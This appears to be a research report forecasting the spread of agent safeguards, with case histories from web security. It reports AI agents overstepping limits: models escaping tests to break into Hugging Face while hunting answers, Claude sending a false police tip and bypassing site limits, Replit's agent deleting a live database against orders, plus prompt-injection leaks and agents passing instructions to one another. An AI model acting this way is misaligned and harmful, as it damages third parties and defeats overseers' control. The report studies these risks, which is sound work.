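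The danger of requiring an outdated safeguard is greater for agents because their safeguards change so quickly. Suppose a 2025 law had required human approval for every risky command. A year later, Anthropic's study found that an automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Vendors might still have had to rely on human approval, or at least keep interrupting users to ask for it.

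The federal email order suggests a way to avoid this. It accepted a `none` policy after 90 days but required `reject` after a year, so agencies knew from the start that monitoring was temporary. The orders also changed as technology did. The 2015 policy told agencies to set up HTTPS so that it could be updated quickly, and the 2017 order made them turn off several outdated forms of encryption. When one of those proved hard to remove from mail systems, the department granted a temporary exception and kept the rest of the order.

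PCI DSS lets merchants choose how to control scripts, which avoids locking in one method. This makes compliance harder to check, because an assessor has to judge each merchant's approach instead of looking for one setting. Anyone writing a rule for agents would face the same choice. Requiring a specific sandbox setting would be easy to verify but could become outdated within a year. A requirement for "adequate protection" would last longer, but vendors could argue that they already provide it.

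An agency that can revise its own orders is better placed than a legislature to name a specific safeguard. The EU finished postponing its high-risk AI rules only in the last week before its own deadline, while Anthropic took about six months to turn auto mode from an optional preview into the default on every plan. A buyer can move almost as fast by changing its requirements when a contract comes up for renewal.

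## Do breaches speed adoption?

Breaches speed adoption when one company can impose the restriction alone and the cause of the harm is plain. In January 2018, browser makers disabled a feature within days of learning about Spectre, a flaw in computer processors. The card industry took more than six years after a theft at British Airways to make shops control the scripts on their payment pages. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' real systems. Both companies quickly restricted their own testing but made much smaller changes to their customers' products.

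### Firesheep, Snowden and the move to HTTPS

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that let someone on a café's open Wi-Fi take over the Facebook or Twitter accounts of other people on the network. It worked because many sites encrypted only the login page, then sent the cookie that kept a user logged in unencrypted. Security specialists had known about this weakness for years, but Firesheep let people without their expertise see it for themselves.

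Three months after Firesheep appeared, Facebook offered HTTPS for the whole site as an optional setting. It didn't make HTTPS the default for everyone until July 2013, partly because many of the other companies' games and apps that ran inside its pages didn't support encryption. Firesheep was probably not the only reason for the change. Facebook had also just discovered that someone was stealing users' passwords across Tunisia, and Google had made HTTPS the default in Gmail nine months before Firesheep appeared.

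Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency began in June 2013. That October, The Washington Post reported from his documents that the agency was collecting address books from webmail services. Yahoo promised to encrypt its webmail by default and did so in January 2014, 12 weeks after the report. Google sped up a project to encrypt traffic between its data centres.

Smaller sites barely reacted to Snowden's disclosures. In August 2015, more than two years after the first of them, Helme found that only about 6% of the million most popular sites redirected visitors to HTTPS. Adoption rose steeply after Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates that December. Its founders had started work in 2012, so Snowden didn't prompt the project, though the alarm he caused may have helped it find sponsors. Yahoo could encrypt its own webmail once it was willing to pay for the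 work, but most small sites needed encryption to become cheaper first.

### British Airways and everyone else's payment pages

For about two weeks in August and September 2018, attackers stole card details from British Airways' website by altering a script that ran on its payment page. The theft was part of a breach that affected more than 400,000 people. A content security policy (CSP) that limited where the page could send data might have stopped the theft, although attackers who could edit the site's files might also have been able to change the policy.

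British Airways removed the script the day it learned of the problem, but it couldn't fix any other company's payment page. Helme's counts show no sign of a rush to adopt CSP, although they would miss a shop that added a policy only to its checkout page.

The card industry published its requirements for scripts on payment pages in March 2022, three and a half years after the theft, and they took effect in March 2025. The theft may have influenced the requirements, but it evidently didn't create enough urgency to impose them quickly.

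### Spectre: removed in days, restored over years

Spectre let a program work out the contents of memory it was not allowed to access, by precisely timing the processor. A malicious web page could in principle use it to read data from another site open in the same browser. SharedArrayBuffer, a browser feature that lets several scripts share memory, made this easier because it could serve as a very accurate clock. Researchers published the flaw on 3 January 2018. Firefox disabled SharedArrayBuffer the next day, and Chrome and Safari had done so by 8 January.

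The browser makers acted on a demonstration, before anyone had reported a victim, which contradicts the common claim that nothing changes until something goes wrong. But their decision was unusually easy. The feature was less than a year old in most browsers, so few sites relied on it, and automatic updates delivered the change to most users.

Restoring the feature safely took much longer. In 2018 Google started running different sites in separate processes on desktop computers, which used about 10–13% more memory, and switched SharedArrayBuffer back on there that July. Firefox restored it in 2020, but only for pages that isolate themselves from other sites. Chrome on desktop adopted the same condition in July 2021, and let sites that weren't ready register for a temporary exemption. A page isolates itself by sending two headers:

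```
Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy: same-origin
Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy: require-corp
```

The first header cuts the page's connection to other sites' windows. The second blocks images, scripts and other outside content unless the site that supplies it allows it. A page may therefore lose adverts or embedded videos, much as it would under a strict CSP. Helme first counted these headers in June 2026, along with Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy, which a site uses to control who may load its files.

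| Header | Sites | Share of responding sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy | 97,929 | 12.0% |
| Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy | 57,719 | 7.0% |
| Cross-Origin-Embedder-Policy | 54,459 | 6.6% |

Isolation needs both of the headers in the example, so at most 6.6% of front pages had it eight years after Spectre. The true share is probably lower, because either header can be set to a value that does nothing. Some of the count may also come from Cloudflare's page for checking whether a visitor is a robot, which sends all three headers and which a crawler would see more often than a person would.

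Low uptake matters less here than it does for CSP, because a site that sends neither header doesn't get SharedArrayBuffer. Browser makers removed the feature from all sites, then restored it for those that accepted a restriction. An agent vendor could do something similar by allowing live browsing only in sessions without access to private data.

### Do breached companies and their rivals spend more?

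Companies rarely publish what they spend on security, so most evidence of how they react to breaches is indirect. JPMorgan Chase is an exception. After a 2014 breach exposed the contact details of 76 million households, its chief executive said the bank would probably double its $250 million annual security budget within five years.

Shinichi Kamiya, René Stulz and colleagues (2021) studied successful attacks on large American companies. After losing customers' financial data, companies tended to strengthen their risk management and cut their chief executives' bonuses. Share prices fell at other companies in the same industry, so investors seem to have treated each attack as information about those companies too. Musaib Ashraf (2022) found that companies tended to improve their internal controls after a breach at a competitor. Neither study measured security spending directly, and better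 controls on paper don't necessarily stop attacks.

Security measures adopted after a breach can also do harm beyond their financial cost. Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann (2019) found that hospitals took up to 2.7 minutes longer to give patients with suspected heart attacks an electrocardiogram in the three years after a data breach. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspected that new security steps, such as extra logins, slowed staff down, but they didn't observe which steps each hospital introduced, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

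### Why some events led to change sooner

The delays on the web were longer when more organisations had to act.

| Event | Change | Delay | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | Browsers disable SharedArrayBuffer | 1 to 5 days | A few browser makers |
| Report on address books | Yahoo encrypts webmail by default | 12 weeks | Yahoo |
| Firesheep | Facebook makes HTTPS the default for everyone | 33 months | Facebook and makers of apps on its site |
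| British Airways | Card industry's script requirements take effect | 79 months | Online shops and their suppliers |

The order makes sense, because a company that controls the whole system can decide on its own, while a shop has to find out what its page loads and get its suppliers to cooperate. But four famous cases are too few to prove a rule, and the changes also differed in how much they broke.

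The cause also has to be clear enough that people agree on the remedy. Firesheep worked because connections were unencrypted, and HTTPS fixed that. After the British Airways theft, a shop could conclude that it needed a CSP, better staff passwords, fewer outside scripts or a different payment company. Each might help, so the theft didn't put strong pressure on shops to adopt any one of them.

### Replit's database and leaks through assistants

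In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose software builds apps from plain-language instructions, deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin. He had told it to make no changes. Wang and colleagues cite the incident as an example of over-broad permissions, because the agent could alter live data while working on a development task. Lemkin eventually recovered the data.

Within days, Replit's chief executive announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. This restricted customers' agents, and it came almost as quickly as the browser makers' response to Spectre. Replit controlled the product, nobody disputed what had gone wrong, and customers lost little they would miss, since few wanted an agent to experiment on live data.

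Companies have mostly responded to researchers' demonstrations of data leaks with narrow repairs. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw through which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data. Microsoft finished fixing it in May without removing Copilot's access to email and documents, and said the flaw had affected no customers.

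OpenAI was slower with the image leak in ChatGPT. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it in April 2023, and OpenAI introduced a partial fix on its website that December. The Mac app was still vulnerable in 2024. OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a much broader restriction, almost three years after Rehberger's report.

Vendors have good reason to prefer narrow fixes, which stop the known attack and let customers keep the feature. But the next researcher may find another way to attack through the same feature. Vendors can also more easily treat a demonstrated leak as an ordinary bug than as a reason to question the assistant's whole combination of abilities.

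### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

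The earliest warning did not prompt any changes. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, almost eight weeks before a security alert on 19 July led to a full investigation. An outage in early July prompted OpenAI to repair the system the agents had been misusing, but the people in charge of that response didn't know how important the agents' earlier activity was. They restarted the tests, and the agents had regained internet access by 8 July.

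Once OpenAI understood the cause, it accepted restrictions that hindered its own research. It began stopping the test on 19 July and later paused some training of models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. It also isolated risky work from the internet and began requiring automated monitoring of the models' reasoning in many tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

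OpenAI's disclosure also changed practice at its rival Anthropic. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the incidents.

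A larger search found another case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The cause was unusually clear and the remedy obvious. By 31 August, Anthropic had made cybersecurity evaluations run offline by default, with a check before each one, and had asked outside testers to follow the same rules. Evaluations that need the internet can get an exception.

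Anthropic's next restriction was broader. It cut live web access for the company's internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The restriction followed incidents, disclosed in October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around limits on others. The company judged the practical impact to be minimal. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July, during an exercise on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic announced the restriction 12 weeks after the false tip, and was apparently unaware for much of that time that the tip had been sent.

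| Incident | Restriction that followed | Delay | Customers' products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Separate development and live databases | Days after the deletion | Changed |
| Copilot leak | Repair of the flaw | About four months after the report | Repaired, with access unchanged |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Tests stopped, some training paused, more isolation | Began the day of the alert | No new restriction announced in OpenAI's account |
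| Claude in cybersecurity tests | Tests stopped, then no internet by default | Same day, then about five weeks | Exempt if the model has its normal safeguards |
| Claude's false police tip | No live web access in internal evaluations | 12 weeks after the tip | No new restriction reported |

It is reasonable to treat customers differently, because the models in the cybersecurity tests ran without some of the protections that come with released products. Anthropic believes those protections would have blocked the attacks. OpenAI found that, in a repeat of the test, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make its model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The difference in set-up is real, though both companies were assessing their own products.

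That argument applies less clearly to the false police tip. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and many customers want agents to submit web forms. Removing live web access from an internal evaluation inconveniences a few researchers, but removing it from the product would make the agent useless for much of its work. In August, while Anthropic was tightening its tests, it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which let customers' agents work with fewer interruptions.

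The companies' internal restrictions were also limited. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or pausing some training and releases, "but neither is stopping."

A company can adopt costly restrictions because it expects trouble, before anything has visibly gone wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in early April because the company thought its defences were falling behind its models. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers, paused most new features, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. But the drive overlooked evaluations run by outside partners, where the incidents took place. Anthropic also wrote this account after the incidents, when it had an interest in showing that it had already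 been careful.

### How common are smaller incidents?

Most organisations that use agents will never have an incident as public as these. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an Enterprise Management Associates survey of 202 technology and security leaders. At 65% of the organisations, agents had acted outside their intended scope. About 29% reported a measurable impact, and 35.6% caught the problem before it did material harm. Cequence Security, which sells products for controlling agents, commissioned the survey, and "outside their intended scope" could cover anything from a misplaced file to a serious leak.

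Incidents don't seem to have made strict limits normal. Only 32.7% of the organisations gave their agents the minimum access they needed. Even if all of those had had an incident, about half of the organisations with incidents would still be giving agents more access than necessary. Yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents didn't have too much access. When an incident stays private and someone cleans up afterwards, the organisation may never ask which permission made it possible.

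Some organisations responded by giving up on the agent. They had paused indefinitely or ended 30% of their pilots. Security was a major factor in nearly half of those cases, which suggests it contributed to stopping roughly one pilot in seven. But many organisations left the abandoned agents' passwords and access in place, so stopping a pilot didn't always remove the risk.

### Does a quiet record mean that agents are safe?

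In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Rehberger argues that a dangerous practice can come to seem normal when it repeatedly causes no harm. He takes the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights, and they accepted it more readily each time the shuttle returned safely. Then a seal failed during a launch on a cold morning, and all seven people aboard died.

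With agents, the process would start when a company lets a model act on untrusted text without close supervision. Usually nothing bad happens. The company then relaxes its checks because "it worked last time" (Rehberger, quoted in Willison 2025). Eventually people mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of good security. They also build their work around what the unrestricted agent can do, so restricting it later is more disruptive.

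Even people who know the danger can fall into this habit. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026), Willison admitted that he ran coding agents with almost no limits and felt reassured each time they did no harm to his computer. The rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users may partly reflect the same habit.

A sceptic could reply that few losses may mean the risk was overrated. Millions of people have used agents, and Willison acknowledged in the same piece that the headline-grabbing attack he kept predicting hadn't happened. Researchers' demonstrations sometimes give the attacker advantages that real criminals lack. In 2009, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley made a similar argument about ordinary security advice. He estimated that if everyone spent a minute a day checking web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a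 hundred times more than all phishing losses. On that view, ignoring a burdensome safeguard may be sensible.

This reply has some force, because a long safe record is evidence, but a single user's record is weak evidence about rare events. Statisticians use a rough rule that after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Someone with 750 safe sessions can therefore rule out a loss rate much above 1 in 250, but even that rate would be far too high for an agent that can empty a bank account. Many users together provide a much stronger record, but only if they notice and report their losses, and the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins.

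A safe record also reflects how often attackers have tried, and that can change quickly. When the CERT Coordination Center warned about cross-site scripting in 2000, it knew of no malicious use. Five years later, a script spread through more than a million MySpace profiles in less than a day. The sceptic's argument is therefore most convincing for agents that work on trusted files, where attackers have little opportunity to interfere, and much weaker for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can send replies. Vendors could help settle the disagreement by publishing how many injection attempts their agents encounter. Agents that encounter many attempts and lose little are probably robust, but a safe record with hardly any attempts may only be luck.

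## How quickly should restrictive safeguards for agents be expected to spread?

Automatic checks on an agent's actions will probably cover more than half of agent use by the end of 2027. Sandboxes that block unlisted websites have about an even chance of reaching that share by the end of 2028. Strict separation of untrusted data, the approach behind CaMeL, probably won't reach it by 2030. These estimates are original to this report. They differ so much because a vendor can switch on a check for everyone with few complaints, while strict separation stops agents from doing work that users want. Safeguards that each user has to find and turn on could take decades to spread, judging by the history of Content Security Policy.

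### When each user has to choose

A new measure often spreads slowly at first, speeds up as more people hear of it, and slows again when only the reluctant remain. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

```
p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(-r(t - m)))
```

Here *p* is the share of adopters at time *t*, *m* is the date when the share reaches half, and *r* is the growth rate. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a factor of *e^r* every year, so two measurements are enough to find *r*. The Web Almanac found a CSP on 18.5% of sites in 2024 and 21.9% in 2025.

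1. The ratio in 2024 was 0.185 / 0.815 = 0.227.
2. The ratio in 2025 was 0.219 / 0.781 = 0.280.
3. The growth rate is ln(0.280 / 0.227), or about 0.21 a year.
4. At half of all sites the ratio is 1, so the remaining time is ln(1 / 0.280) / 0.21, or about six years.

On this calculation, half of sites will have a CSP in 2031. But a logistic curve can be fitted exactly to any two rising points, so the fit can't show whether the forecast is wrong. Other reasonable choices of data give very different dates.

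| Data | Growth rate per year | Half of sites by |
|---|---|---|
| Web Almanac, 2024 to 2025 | 0.21 | 2031 |
| Same, with the gap two points wider | 0.34 | 2029 |
| Same, with the gap two points narrower | 0.09 | 2040 |
| Same, without the unexplained Android policy | 0.05 | 2054 |
| Web Almanac, 2022 to 2024 | 0.14 | 2034 |
| Helme, 2022 to 2026 | 0.22 | 2032 |
| Helme, 2015 to 2020 | 0.81 | 2023 |

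The second and third rows move each figure by one percentage point, in opposite directions. An error that small would bring the date forward by two years or push it back by nine. The fourth row removes the Android-related policy that made up 12% of mobile CSP headers in 2025, which leaves almost no growth. This may understate growth, because the Web Almanac changed how it ranked policies that year, so the Android policy could have been just as common in 2024.

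The row for 2022 to 2024 uses the 2024 Web Almanac's figure of a 27% rise in CSP adoption since its previous edition. The last two rows use the counts in Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* and assume that the same number of sites responded to every crawl. The forecast in the last row had clearly failed by 2026, when the share was only about a fifth.

The formula also assumes that every site will eventually adopt. If only 60% ever do, the two Web Almanac figures imply that adoption would reach half of all sites in 2034, and if only 40% do, it would never reach half. Two data points aren't enough to determine the maximum share, and a longer series wouldn't be either until growth starts to slow.

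Even the six-year estimate is for sites with any CSP, including the many whose policies don't restrict scripts. In June 2026, 5.1% of responding sites had a policy with a nonce. At a growth rate of 0.21, nonces would take about 14 more years to reach half of sites.

An optional safeguard for agents would start from a much lower share. If 1% of ChatGPT users have Lockdown Mode on, half would have it on in about 22 years at CSP's recent growth rate, or in less than six years at its early rate. This comparison suggests that voluntary adoption of a safeguard that limits what agents can do would take anywhere from several years to several decades.

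### When the vendor chooses for everyone

The web's record looks different for measures that someone else can switch on. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* (2026), controls that an infrastructure provider could enable improved steadily over ten years, while those that needed a site's owner to finish the configuration did not. For defaults, the total share of use with a safeguard on is a sum over platforms:

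```
A = s1*u1 + s2*u2 + ... + sn*un
```

Each *s* is a platform's share of all agent use, and each *u* is the share of that platform's use that has the safeguard on. In an invented example, three platforms have 40%, 35% and 25% of agent use. A quarter of users turn the safeguard off where it is on by default, and 5% turn it on where it is off by default.

| Platforms with the safeguard on by default | Calculation | Total with it on |
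|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 5% |
| The largest | 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.05 | 33% |
| The two largest | 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.05 | 57.5% |
| All three | 0.75 | 75% |

Adoption rises in jumps of 28, 24.5 and 17.5 percentage points, and may hardly change between them. A researcher who measured it twice before the first jump might find 5% both times and conclude that the safeguard wasn't spreading. It is more useful to forecast which vendor will change its default next, which an adoption curve can't show.

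The share of people who opt out matters almost as much as the number of vendors. Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off, so 25% is a reasonable first guess for the opt-out rate. But those users were avoiding frequent interruptions. Fewer people should opt out of a check that rarely interrupts them, and many more could opt out of a sandbox that blocks a site they need. If 60% opted out in the invented example, adoption would be 19% with one vendor's default, 31% with two, and only 40% with all three.

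People who dislike a restriction can also leave the platform. Suppose a quarter of the largest platform's users switch to a competitor instead of opting out of its default restriction. Total adoption is still 33%, because they wouldn't have used the safeguard anyway. But the vendor loses a quarter of its customers, which helps explain why vendors prefer restrictions that are easy to turn off.

### How long a change of default takes

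Google announced the SameSite rule for cookies in May 2019, later suspended enforcement, and resumed it about 14 months after the announcement. *Claude Code Auto Mode* dates the preview of auto mode to 24 March 2026, so Anthropic took less than five months to make it the default on most plans. Agent vendors seem to move about three times as fast as browser makers, though other defaults complicate the comparison.

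| Measure | Starting point | Default for most users | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SameSite rule in Chrome | Announced May 2019 | Resumed July 2020 | 14 months |
| Claude Code auto mode | Preview, March 2026 | August 2026 | Under 5 months |
| Chrome's warning before HTTP pages | Optional, 2022 | October 2026 | About 4 years |
| Removal of third-party cookies in Chrome | Announced January 2020 | Abandoned | Never |
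| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | Optional, February 2026 | No plan announced | Nearly 10 months so far |

The SameSite count starts with an announcement, but the auto mode count starts with a working preview. SameSite took about four years from its first optional version, and auto mode took one week from the announcement that the default would change. Whichever of these starting points is used for both, Anthropic was far more than three times as fast.

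That speed was partly due to the platform, which didn't require website owners to change anything. Anthropic also limited the March preview to two Claude models and left it off by default in the desktop app.

The small loss of functionality was probably more important. Browser makers took less than a week to disable SharedArrayBuffer after Spectre, when few sites relied on it, but Google never managed to remove third-party cookies, which an industry depended on. Similarly, among agent vendors, Anthropic quickly adopted a check that reduced interruptions, while OpenAI has left Lockdown Mode optional. Five or six cases are too few to separate the two explanations cleanly, especially since no agent vendor seems to have taken a popular ability away from all its existing users by default.

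A strict default may be easier to set before people get used to a looser one. By November 2025, OpenAI's Codex command-line program blocked outgoing network connections unless the user allowed them (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). This restriction significantly limits what the agent can do, but users have accepted it well enough for OpenAI to keep it. New agent products launch far more often than new browsers do, so vendors get more chances to start with a strict default.

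### Where the web may be a poor guide

Strict CSPs were slow to spread largely because somebody had to rewrite old pages. AI agents can now do much of that kind of work. For example, when Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to evaluate a new sandbox that couldn't run on the machine Claude was using, Claude moved the tests to another service, collected the results and planned to delete the temporary set-up afterwards. A developer could similarly ask an agent to work out which files and websites a project needs, which is the tedious part of sandboxing.

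AI doesn't always repair what a restriction breaks, though. Willison quotes a member of a software team that asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The model "made the insecure things secure by turning them off", and every feature stopped working. We can't tell from one anecdote how common such failures are, but it shows why people may hesitate to use an agent's strict rules without testing them first.

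Data on CSP adoption can test this argument. If AI makes migration easy, more sites should start to adopt strict policies in the next few crawls. The growth rate in the Web Almanac's data did rise from 0.14 before 2024 to 0.21 afterwards, but the Android policy could account for that. The effect of AI should appear first in the number of sites using nonces, because nonces require changes to a site's code.

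Attackers may also move faster than they did on the web, where five years passed between the first official warning about cross-site scripting and the MySpace worm. On 27 August 2026, 13 days after auto mode became the default on most plans, Willison described Johann Rehberger's attack on it. Rehberger reported that the attack ran malicious code about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and issued a command to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

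The 13 days somewhat overstate attackers' speed, because auto mode had been available since March and Rehberger is a researcher, not a criminal. Still, vendors can expect experts to test any popular safeguard almost immediately. Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox, limiting their network access and keeping passwords out of reach. Faster attacks should therefore push vendors to rely less on a model's checks and more on limits that ordinary software enforces.

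The strongest reason to expect slower adoption is that models are getting better at resisting attacks. In Trajectory Labs' trial, a hard limit would have stopped only about nine in every 10,000 attempts against recent Claude models, so a customer might reasonably refuse to give up live browsing for it. The same limit would look much more valuable to someone using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was far more vulnerable.

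The attacks in that trial worked by giving the model instructions. Rehberger's attack didn't need Claude to obey any, as a reader pointed out to Willison, because it exploited the files and programs around the model. Better resistance to injected instructions might not have stopped it. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025). Models have improved a lot since then, but even a check that is right 99% of the time leaves failures for an attacker to exploit, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out.

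Robust models will probably reduce demand for hard limits more among ordinary users than among banks, governments and other likely targets, because an attacker who has to make thousands of attempts will choose a valuable victim.

### What other forecasters expected

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how many agents will run in sandboxes or with untrusted data kept separate. The closest is from the business research firm Gartner, which expects more than half of enterprises to use AI security platforms by 2028 (Gartner, 2026). These products monitor AI activity and apply a company's rules across applications. A company could buy one and leave it in monitoring mode, so the forecast could come true without many agents losing any access.

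Gartner (2025) also predicted that "guardian agents", which supervise other agents, would take 10% to 15% of the agent market by 2030. That figure measures market share rather than use, so it is compatible with an 80% chance that automatic checks cover most use by the end of 2027. For example, Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for its classifier, so millions of people could use such a check without adding anything to the market for guardian agents.

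Other forecasts concern the harm that might lead vendors to tighten their defaults. Gartner (2026) expects 25% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that a company's use of agents would cause a public breach and lead to employees being dismissed during the year. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was public, but it came from an internal test, not from a business using agents in its work. The forecast about dismissals is hard to judge because companies may not disclose why they dismissed someone.

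In January 2026, Willison predicted that "we're finally going to solve sandboxing" within a year, meaning that people would stop running other people's code where it could steal their data or delete their files. That hasn't happened. In November he was still experimenting with new designs, and many popular agents still start without a sandbox. His prediction was more accurate about the tools, which improved a great deal, than about people's habits.

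Willison also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents, perhaps a worm that spread through them by prompt injection. The Hugging Face incident attracted as much attention as he expected, but Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. A malicious package that Claude uploaded during one of Anthropic's tests was closer to a worm because it ran on 15 real systems, but it didn't spread between them, and another system removed it within an hour.

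His forecasting record is a reason for caution. His earlier warnings of a major prompt injection attack hadn't come true, and he said of his 2025 predictions that "with hindsight I did very badly".

Forecasting platforms have also predicted harm too early. In 2023, the median forecast from 43 people on Metaculus was that someone would first use an agent to do significant harm in May 2024. Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) was still unresolved about a year after that date. Two markets on Manifold, where people bet with play money, concerned much greater harm. In mid-2025, traders in Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a 34% chance that AI would cause an incident with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21%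 in April 2026, but only a handful of people had traded in it, so that figure is weak evidence.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about what models could do. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked about systems outside an AI's designated environment. The 14 people who answered in 2025 gave a median date of July 2028 and only a 25% chance of it happening before the end of January 2027. The Hugging Face break-in seems to qualify, and it became public two years before the median date. Another group correctly gave only a 5% chance of such a report before 2025, but their question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), was easy because it opened just three weeks before the deadline.

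People who followed direct tests of hacking ability were less surprised. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* points out that several benchmarks had already shown leading models finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities. Models could therefore cause harm earlier than many forecasters expected, while large losses came later. A forecast of how quickly safeguards will spread shouldn't depend on a disaster happening in any particular year.

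### Estimates for three kinds of safeguard

The table gives the estimated chance that each safeguard will be on for more than half of interactive sessions with widely used agents. The last column gives an 80% probability interval for the share of those sessions with the safeguard on at the end of 2028. All the figures are judgements based on the evidence so far, not the output of a model.

| Safeguard | Over half by end of 2027 | Over half by end of 2028 | Over half by end of 2030 | Share of sessions at end of 2028 |
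|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks on risky actions | 80% | 90% | 93% | 50–90% |
| Sandboxes that limit files and network | 30% | 50% | 75% | 20–80% |
| Strict separation of untrusted data | 1% | 3% | 10% | 0–15% |

Automatic checks are already the default on most Claude Code plans, and Anthropic said in late October that most of its other apps would follow on Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI has a similar check in Codex that its own staff adopted within days. Users lose little, and vendors can promote the change as a convenience. The main doubt is whether enough of the market will follow. Suppose, as another invented example, that vendors with 60% of agent use switch checks on by default, 15% of their users opt out, and 5% of people elsewhere opt in. Checks would then cover 53% of use, so one large vendor could decide whether they reach a majority. A check can also be on and still fail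 to stop an attack, as Rehberger's attack showed.

Adoption of default sandboxes is harder to predict because isolating files is much easier than limiting network access. Vendors have made good progress on isolating files. Anthropic runs code in Claude.ai inside an isolated environment and gives its Cowork agent a complete virtual machine, as Willison noted in May. As more people use agents that run on a vendor's computers instead of their own, they will get this isolation without choosing it. Network access is harder to limit because users keep needing new websites and services.

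Newer designs make the network limits less painful. In November, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released sandboxes that send all web traffic through a filter with a list of permitted sites. The user can edit the list while the agent is working. The agent can also use a service that needs a password without ever seeing the password:

1. The agent's code in the sandbox holds a meaningless placeholder.
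2. It sends a request containing the placeholder.
3. The filter checks that the destination is on the list.
4. If it is, the filter replaces the placeholder with the real password and passes the request on.

An attacker who took over the code could steal only the placeholder. They could still misuse any permitted service while they had control, so the list of permitted services has to be short.

Deno's history is a reason to doubt that a safer design will be widely adopted on its merits alone. Like the far more popular Node.js, Deno runs programs written in JavaScript, but it blocks access to files and the network unless the user permits it. In October 2026 Cloudflare bought the company behind Deno and announced that development would end after another year. Ryan Dahl, who created both Deno and Node.js, explained that Deno had put its effort into behaving exactly as Node.js did, and that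 "marginal performance or UX or security benefits are not enough". Developers had a safer default for years, but most stayed with the product that ran their existing code. Agents may be different because a large vendor can change the default in a product people already use.

A serious attack on ordinary users would make sandboxes more likely to cover most sessions. The 50% estimate for the end of 2028 assumes a 40% chance of an attack bad enough to make several vendors reconsider their defaults. Sandboxes would have about a 70% chance of covering most sessions with such an attack and about 37% without one, which averages to about 50% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 37%). Someone almost certain that such an attack will happen should expect sandboxes only a little sooner, because some vendors would respond with a narrow fix.

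Sandboxes could also become common without preventing agents from influencing one another. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted in October, described agents in separate sandboxes that found they could leave instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages. The instructions changed what the other agents did. Personal agents could influence one another in the same way through email and shared documents, which people are unlikely to give up.

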